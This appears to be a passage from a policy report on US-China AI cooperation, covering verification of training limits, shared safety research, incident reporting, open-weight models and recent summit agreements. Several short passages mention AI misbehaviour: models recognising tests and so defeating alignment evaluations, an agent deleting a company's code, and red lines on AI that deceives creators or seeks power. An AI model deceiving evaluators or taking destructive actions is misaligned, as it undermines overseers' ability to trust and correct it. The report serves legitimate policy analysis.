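There is less room for a deal with countries that hope to reach the frontier themselves. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are trying to do so. These countries want compute and know-how more than subscriptions, and a leader that provides either may create another competitor. Possible compromises include renting them a capped amount of compute or giving them a vote in a joint project.

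Benefit sharing can do much less to win agreement between the United States and China. China's own models are only months behind, so it would gain little from access to American ones. Advanced chips and training methods would help it much more, but sharing them would also shift the balance of power between the two countries. Money is less sensitive, but a payment large enough to make up for losing the race would be very hard to defend in either country.

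The two could still promise each other part of the prize as insurance. If each pledged 20% of the prize to the other, the difference between winning and losing would shrink from 100 points to 60, and each would have less reason to skip precautions. In the worked example, the expected share of a leader with a 70% chance of winning would fall only from 70% to 62%, well above the 43% it needs. But each would have to believe that the other would keep its promise after winning, when it would have the least need to.

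Governments are more likely to share things that also protect themselves. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other governments, including China's, its satellite-tracking data to help prevent collisions in orbit. Governments could share AI tools that find security flaws or detect new epidemics for the same reason, provided the recipient could not easily turn them into weapons.

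## Does verification serve both sides or favour one?

Verification can serve both sides and still favour one. It lets rivals make deals that neither would otherwise trust, so both can gain. But inspectors learn more than whether a state is keeping its promises, and the state that is ahead in AI has more secrets to lose.

In the earlier race example, slowing down together raises the leader's expected result from 36 points to 61.5 and the follower's from 4 to 23.5. Without verification, each may suspect the other of racing in secret, so neither slows down and both miss the gain. Suppose inspectors learn enough about the leader's methods to cut its chance of winning from 70% to 60%. The leader then expects 52 points and the follower 33. Both still do better than they would by racing, but the inspections have shifted 9.5 points from the leader to the follower.

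If the deal cuts the risk of disaster only from 20% to 15%, the same leak leaves the leader with exactly 36 points, the same as it would expect from racing without the leak, so it has no reason to sign. The leak would also still affect both states if the deal ended and they went back to racing. The leader would then expect 28 points instead of 36, and the follower 12 instead of 4.

### Too little transparency or too much

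Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states have often failed to agree on arms limits because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that could help a rival in a war or an arms race, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. An arms race costs both sides money, so they should usually be able to agree on limits that save it. Many scholars blame their failure to do so on the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but refuses because of what else they would learn.

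An agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, with illustrative numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose a deal gives two states 20 points to share and ends if the inspected state cheats. That state can start a secret weapons programme for 2 points. The programme has a 20% chance of success, and success would be worth 60 points more to the state than getting caught. Cheating therefore brings an expected 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10 points, but it may cost the state the deal. If inspectors detect an unsuccessful attempt with probability *t*, the state complies as long as

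20 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) ≥ 10,

which means that *t* has to be at least 37.5%.

Suppose that full access (*t* = 1) would let the inspecting state take 30 points from the other, and partial access proportionately less. The inspecting state will keep the deal only if its share is worth at least 30*t*. The inspected state needs at least 10 points, because it could always expel the inspectors and arm openly. They have only 20 points to share, so *t* can be at most 33%. But inspectors now have to detect at least 60% of unsuccessful attempts, because the more the inspecting state needs, the less is left to reward the other for complying.

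| What the inspecting state could take with full access | Lowest *t* that deters cheating | Highest *t* that is safe | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 100% | Yes |
| 10 points | 43% | 100% | Yes |
| 16 points | 47% | 63% | Yes |
| 30 points | 60% | 33% | No |

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspection reveals nothing the other side can exploit. This assumes that enough access makes cheating visible. The assumption is safer for warships than for software, since an inspector can have an AI model's complete code and still not know what the model will do.

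Coe and Vaynman's historical cases include Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. Coe and Vaynman also find that the superpowers agreed to inspections, as they did for missiles in the 1980s, only when the inspections seemed to pose little danger to other secrets.

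These cases show that the trade-off is common, but not how often it decided the outcome, since domestic opponents also blocked agreements. Coe and Vaynman answer that much of this opposition comes from the trade-off itself, because neither side accepts inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

### The bioweapons protocol of 2001

Fear of exposing secrets also helped defeat an attempt to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Governments began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had drafted a compromise under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive occasional visits, and accept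 investigations of suspected breaches.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He argued that it would do little to catch cheats but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought the protocol failed both requirements. Changing the number of visits could not easily fix this. A biological weapons programme can be small and use much the same equipment as a vaccine maker, so reliable checks would have to be very intrusive.

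The United States also had more to reveal than most countries, because it had the largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme. That September, The New York Times reported that parts of this programme were secret and came close to what the convention bans. Many American allies were ready to accept Tóth's draft, but the talks collapsed, and the convention still had no inspection system two decades later. The Bush administration disliked several other treaties, so secrecy may not have been its only reason for opposing the draft.

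### What inspectors would learn about AI

Large AI projects are easier to find than biological weapons programmes. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months, in data centres that use a lot of power. But an AI data centre does much the same work whether its operator is complying with an agreement or breaking it, so inspectors have to look inside. There they could find the model, the code that trained it and its users' data, which are among the industry's most valuable secrets.

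| What to check | Possible methods | What the check could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Registers, tracking from factory to data centre | Total computing power and where it is |
| Data centres | Satellite and infrared images, power records | Location and capacity |
| Large training runs | Billing records, sensors, network monitors, features built into chips | Size and timing, and in closer checks, training methods and data |
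| Claims about a model | Safety tests, re-running part of the training | The model itself, its training data and its weaknesses |
| Any of these | Staff interviews, whistleblowers, national intelligence | Anything that staff know |

The same checks would not worry the United States and China equally. American developers are ahead, so they have more to lose from inspectors seeing their training methods. China may have more to lose from a count of its chips, which could show how far its own chip industry has come and how many American chips got past the export controls. Coe and Vaynman would also expect any inspection to worry China more, because a government that publishes little about itself has more to hide from inspectors. The two states could balance what they reveal, for example by pairing a count of Chinese chips with checks on American training runs. Each check would still reveal just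 as much, but the exposure could be shared more evenly.

### How ready are the methods?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that developers are using their declared computing power as they say and checking that nobody is using large amounts of undeclared computing power. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient on its own. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

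Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation, though it is unclear how well these would work against a state determined to hide something. The technical layers could give stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues think they need substantial research before anyone could rely on them. The six layers also cover only large projects, which use thousands of chips for several months.

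*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who uses how many chips, and power meters can give a rough idea of a data centre's activity. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95% accuracy, but only in cooperative data centres. No published study shows how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

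Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. One of these is a chip that meters its own calculations. In one design, the extra circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the chips would need another 4 years to become widespread. On that estimate, if work started now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get the feature into every chip.

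External devices could arrive sooner, because existing data centres could add them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to monitor every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world without either side having to trust a processor made by the other. Their device would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data that passes through. The hash does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the operator later substituted different data. An auditor could pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the agreed rules.

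Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Two hostile intelligence services would need much longer to convince themselves that it was safe. Even so, the cost is tiny compared with that of a data centre, so governments have little reason to wait for a treaty before building the device.

Limits on AI research would require closer inspection than limits on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including ways to monitor high-risk organisations and find covert projects, and names loss of privacy as one of their drawbacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for starting early on methods that will take a long time to develop, however much is spent, and adds that good verification has helped bring about past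 agreements.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Some researchers want hardware that prevents violations instead of only revealing them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that each come with a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant case. This processor would monitor the AI chip and produce claims about the chip's work that other states could verify. Under one type of agreement, it would only provide evidence that the chip had followed the rules, and under another it would also stop the chip from breaking them.

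Aarne and Petrie argue that preventing violations is more stable than detecting them, partly because a state can break an agreement that relies on detection and put all its chips to forbidden use the same day. If the chips themselves block that use, the state first has to defeat or replace them, which gives other states time to respond.

The simplified model supports this argument. If guarantee processors cut a cheat's chance of success from 20% to 10% in the row where no deal was possible, any *t* between about 13% and 53% would both deter cheating and protect the inspected state. Prevention therefore reduces how much inspectors need to see.

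Both sides would have to trust the hardware. China already worries about backdoors in the chips that American laboratories test before export. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and that the chip could lock itself if the two disagree. In their illustration, this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Representatives of each bloc would also watch the factories, and testers would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and more than a 99% chance with a batch of 5,000.

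Prevention also gives power to whoever writes the rules. A state that could change those rules on its own might disable its rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, but a state with a veto could also block rules that the others urgently need. Because most of today's AI chips have no guarantee processor, governments would still have to track those chips for years.

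### Choosing what to measure

Parties also have to agree on what to limit. Most treaty proposals limit the total computation used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Computation is relatively easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so governments would have to revise the limit often. Tests for dangerous abilities measure the hazard more directly, but they cannot yet establish that a model is safe.

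On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

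Perplexity is a single number, so a developer can report it without revealing how it trained the model, though rivals can still learn something from it. Pachocki acknowledges that competitors can see from OpenAI's figures where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

The figures are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. A total error of 1.5 on a word, for example, is 0.75 per token if the word is split into two tokens and 0.5 if it is split into three. Comparing error per token directly would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily solve this by testing every company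 on the same data.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own figures but identified three drawbacks of using them as a limit. One is that perplexity misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks such as writing code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on this pretraining measure but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

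Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to cause misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's figures support the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If the same were true of the leading labs' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That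 would still be a substantial slowdown, and Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

They also explain that to enforce the limit, auditors would have to read a company's training algorithms and data to check that it had reported its perplexity honestly. This would expose the secrets that reporting a single number seemed to protect. And if companies kept improving their algorithms without using them, one that broke the limit could catch up very quickly, leaving the others little time to respond. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would judge compliance.

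Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are overall, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger, but collecting them can reveal more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

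Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, unusually deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the company had removed important evidence. This is a promising model for inspection, since the inspector sees much more than the public does. But METR does not build competing models, and an inspector from a rival state would be much harder to trust. The rival state would also be reluctant to rely on conclusions whose evidence it could not see.

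### What would make verification a joint gain?

The most valuable technical advance would be a way to answer one agreed question and reveal nothing else. For example, a device might confirm that a training run stayed below a certain size, or that a lab's perplexity figure was correct, without showing anyone the code or the data. In the simplified model, this would reduce what the inspecting state could exploit. If full access let it take 15 points instead of 30, a deal would become possible for any *t* between about 46% and 67%, whereas before no value of *t* allowed one.

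Both governments would also need to be confident that the device had no backdoor. They could design it together, each supply one of two redundant parts, or let each other's engineers attack prototypes. Testing prototypes on ordinary computing jobs would risk few secrets, so rivals could start testing long before they agreed on any limits.

Until such devices exist, the United States and China could still verify modest commitments. They could declare their largest data centres, compare the declarations with satellite images and power use, and give staff a safe way to report violations. These measures might support a temporary limit on the largest training runs, provided neither side could gain a decisive lead before the other noticed a breach. They would not support limits on research or on perplexity, because checking those requires access to the code and data that each side most wants to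 protect. The leader has the most to lose from crude inspections, so it has a particular interest in paying for better verification tools.

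## Which safety work can rivals do together?

The United States and China could develop better verification tools together. Many researchers think rivals can cooperate on safety work in general, since an AI disaster, or a criminal with a powerful model, could harm people in both countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by more than 100 specialists, argues that agreeing on priorities and sharing many of the results often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost".

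Rivals can share some safety work without helping each other compete, but not all of it. If a developer warns its competitors that its AI agent deleted a company's code, they learn almost nothing they could use against it. If the developer explains how to make agents reliable, its competitors' agents become safer, but also more useful to their customers and their countries' armed forces.

### What the scientists agreed on

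The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed those from Beijing and Venice. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

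The Beijing statement proposed red lines against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. In Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urged governments to prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification. Developers would have to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, adds that countries could make market access depend on compliance.

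The Singapore meetings were larger and more technical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting with participants from 11 countries, and a second meeting in May 2026 had participants from 13. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and a Chinese state think tank. They agreed on research priorities in risk assessment, safer development, control of finished systems, and society's ability to withstand failures. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", such as risk thresholds and some verification methods, in which even competitors gain by sharing.

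These agreements show that experts from both countries can describe the dangers in the same terms, but they are weaker evidence of what governments would accept. Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took part in both series, so the two series are not independent. The 2025 contributors spoke only for themselves, and neither Singapore list includes anyone from a US federal agency. The 2026 contributors also disagreed about which research should come first.

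Governments may put other priorities ahead of safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international dialogue on AI governance. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments alone ranked building up countries' AI capacity first.

### Which areas leak the least?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of work for four risks. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival more than one's own side, expose other secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage or misuse.

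| Area | Advances frontier AI | Helps a rival more | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

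Protocols are written standards and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score best for cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Infrastructure, such as testing software or a joint computing cluster, scores worst because a cluster built for safety research can train other models too, and a partner could hide a backdoor in shared code.

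Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas, without ruling out the other two. They ranked the areas by how safe they are to share and did not compare the benefits, so the safest areas may not be the ones most worth sharing. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and the Chinese government might rate some of the risks differently. The four areas also leave out most research on making models behave as intended, which is what many people mean by "AI safety".

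### Making models reliable

Both sides gain if one side's research stops the other from losing control of a system. But the same research often makes the system more useful. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make the model both safer and more useful.

Suppose the United States shares a technique that reduces a shared hazard by an amount worth 10 points to each side, and that the technique also makes Chinese models more capable. The United States already has the technique, so it gains only the 10 points. The formula for relative gains then shows when it would share:

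| Extra capability for China | US gain | Chinese gain | *k* below which the US shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 points | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 10 points | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 30 points | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

Reliability research on AI agents probably belongs near the bottom of this table. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes worries about reliability and security as a leading bottleneck to companies' adoption of agents, and says progress in these areas enables innovation as much as it improves safety. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a competitor gives up almost nothing by sharing it.

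Other research has less commercial value. A method for removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model makes it slightly less capable, so a rival that adopts the method gains little besides safety. The same is true of evidence that a popular training method fails, though a rival would also save the time it might have spent discovering this.

### Testing for danger

If Chinese developers get better at spotting dangerous abilities in their own models, Americans are safer, and vice versa. But a good test has to draw out the most a model can do, and the methods for doing that can also help developers build more capable models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

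Tests of weapons-related skills are hard to write because they require specialist knowledge of pathogens, chemicals or computer networks. A test that measures progress towards a dangerous ability could also guide someone who wants to build it. And if developers train their models on the test questions, the scores become a less reliable measure of the models' abilities.

Rivals can still share a good deal. The 2025 Singapore Consensus suggests that a country may want to warn others if it finds that a new system could help criminals everywhere, but keep secret its methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities. Rivals could also work together on how to tell whether a test works, which both need to know because some models now recognise when they are being tested. When Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model said it was being tested so often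 that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

### Reporting incidents

The Singapore Consensus compares safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information. The comparison fits incident reports best. A developer that learns how a competitor's agent deleted a company's files can check its own agents for the same fault. The competitor loses little by sharing the report, apart from some embarrassment.

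Aviation's practice of sharing incident reports fits AI less well when the incident involves a flaw that others could exploit. Until developers fix the flaw, a rival government might use a detailed report as instructions for an attack. Reports from military systems would also reveal what those systems do. Aircraft makers face less of this problem, since knowing why an airliner's door failed has little military use.

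Governments could report incidents in stages, sending a short warning at once and the technical details after a fix. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, which incidents they must report, and who receives the reports. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet.

### When nuclear rivals shared their locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union, according to a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that Bucknall and colleagues cite. A Soviet weapon fired by accident or by a rogue officer could have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks. The locks did not make the weapons more powerful, and the early ones were simple enough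 to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

In the 1990s China asked for help with similar locks, but the Clinton administration refused because it thought the information would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear weapons, but not the locks. Pakistani officials worried that American technology inside their warheads might contain a hidden off switch.

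In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Ding explains the difference largely by how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a conversation, but sharing a complex device requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which takes more trust and exposes more secrets. By this reasoning, a list of ways AI agents fail is like an early lock. A training method that works only with a lab's own code and data is more like a modern lock, because the lab might have to hand over much of its system to make the method useful.

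### Would cooperation add anything?

The United States shared the idea of the locks without asking for anything in return. The objection to trading chips for safety promises applies here too, because a state has no reason to make concessions for work that its rival would do anyway. Much cooperation happens without any deal. American and Chinese researchers coauthor more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' main foreign partner on AI safety papers.

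The objection is right about payment, but joint work can benefit both sides even when neither pays the other. Suppose a research project would cost 12 points and be worth 10 to each side. Neither would do it alone, but if they split the cost, each gains 4. If the project costs 8 points, either side would gain 2 by doing it alone, but each would rather wait for the other to do it and gain the full 10. Splitting the cost gives each side a gain of 6 and removes the reason to wait.

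Most safety research is cheap compared with the data centres it has to keep up with, so projects like the one that costs 8 are probably more common. Governments mainly need to let researchers on such projects meet and publish, and perhaps agree on who does what. A joint laboratory would be harder to justify. The international fusion project ITER, which pools money and expertise from several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, and AI changes much faster than fusion.

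### Could safer systems speed up the race?

Joint safety research might lead AI developers to race faster, just as better brakes may lead drivers to drive faster. In the earlier race example, if the research cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, the leader would expect 53 points instead of 36 and the follower 17 instead of 4. But a deal to slow down, which would cut the risk to 5%, would now add only 15 points in total instead of 45, so the rivals would have less reason to make one. If they both then raced faster and pushed the risk back up to 20%, they would expect 36 and 4 points again, the same as without the research.

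The research would do harm only if the extra speed more than canceled out the benefit, which is not guaranteed. The objection applies equally to safety research that each country does alone. Still, it gives rivals a reason to be selective about what they share. Better tests and incident reports can show that a system is dangerous, which is a reason to slow down. Reliability methods remove a reason to slow down, so they are safer to share alongside some limit on speed.

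### Criminals and freely released models

Governments that spy on each other can still want to stop the same criminals. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to cooperate against money laundering through cryptocurrency. In a similar effort on AI, both countries could screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that a would-be bioterrorist turned away by an American supplier could not simply order from a Chinese one. Neither would have to reveal much, and each would gain from the other's screening.

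Cooperating against cybercrime is harder, although *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding) lists cybersecurity among five areas where cooperation brings clear benefits with few security concerns. An intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw secret so it can exploit it. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, doubts that either government would give up its own ability to use AI for new kinds of cyberattack. Joint action can also reveal how an agency tracks hackers, and it breaks down if one government protects hackers the other is chasing.

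The most difficult case is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Werbach notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu release their best models this way, while most American labs release only weaker ones. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Users can easily remove the models' safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it has spread. The Consensus therefore calls managing these risks a shared interest, while recognising that open models also spread power more widely and help safety researchers.

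Two countries can both benefit from a safety measure but lose different amounts by adopting it. Suppose that if China held back one powerful model, the reduction in criminal misuse would be worth 8 points each to China and the United States, but China would lose 12 points in users and influence. China would be 4 points worse off overall, so it would release the model. The United States could change that with a side payment worth between 4 and 8 points. But if a company in a third country then released an equally capable model, the United States would have paid without getting the reduction in misuse.

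China might agree more readily to measures that let it keep releasing models. One is to filter the training data. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as safeguards added after training did. Another measure, which few developers take now, is to retrain a model for harmful purposes before releasing it, to find out what a criminal could do with it.

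Filtering is less promising against cyberattacks, because the coding skill that helps an attacker is also what customers want. But the companies with the strongest closed models can find flaws in widely used software months before open models can. If they report those flaws to the software's maintainers, in China as well as the United States, both countries have time to fix them.

An agreement on open-weight models would be unusually easy to check. American and Chinese testers could download each other's models and try to retrain them for harm, without visiting a data centre or asking for secrets. But they would find a breach only after release, when the model was already on computers around the world. The agreement would therefore have to require tests before release, and each side would have to rely partly on the other's word that its developers had done them.

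## What have governments agreed on about AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents and, by American accounts, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has accepted a legal duty or any means of checking compliance, and most of these agreements are recorded only in each side's own account of a meeting. They are a first test of the six conditions for a joint gain, but an easy one, because neither side gave up much.

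### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in much the same words. It was the first specific limit on what AI should do that the two leaders had agreed on, and it came six months after the fruitless official talks in Geneva.

The statement required no change in United States policy, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for any decision to launch. China has given no sign of wanting to let a machine decide either. Neither side can check the other, since an inspector would have to examine nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most secret possessions. But a state that let software launch its missiles would endanger itself as well as its rival,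 so neither has much reason to cheat.

The statement still offers some reassurance and a precedent. But Biden had two months left in office, and nothing in it obliged a successor to repeat it.

### Two accounts of the same summits

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI and to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House presented a package of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". A vague phrase lets both sides announce a success while putting off the question of who gets what.

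Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. If asking for talks looks like weakness, each government has a reason to wait for the other to ask.

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade consultations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks began with the same officials as the tariff talks, so a trade quarrel could interrupt both.

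Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of the outcome, and neither document is a signed agreement. The American one is a White House fact sheet, the basis for *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), which calls the outcome a "pact". The Chinese one is a one-page list that China's foreign ministry (2026) published as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, with AI as the seventh item. Separately, the two armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

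The two governments' accounts of September and November overlap only in part:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Yes, with no definition of an incident | Yes, with no definition of an incident |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected to exchange best practices | Not in the September list |
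| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | No specific mechanism |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | A general call to keep AI under human control |

The US and Chinese accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. A hotline can still work if the two sides use different names, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat one government's account as proof of what the other accepted.

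At the same summit, the two governments made more specific commitments on trade than on AI. They agreed on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side. The White House also announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Anyone can check those promises against customs records. The AI item sets a date for the next conversation but includes no comparable figure.

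### What happened in Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said "we didn't get into the definition". Some headlines still treated this as an agreement.

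China's foreign ministry said that Xi asked China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks, and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability, but that plan concerns the relationship as a whole.

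Trump's descriptions of Xi's position may also be unreliable. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day. Eight weeks later, Trump said they both favoured guardrails.

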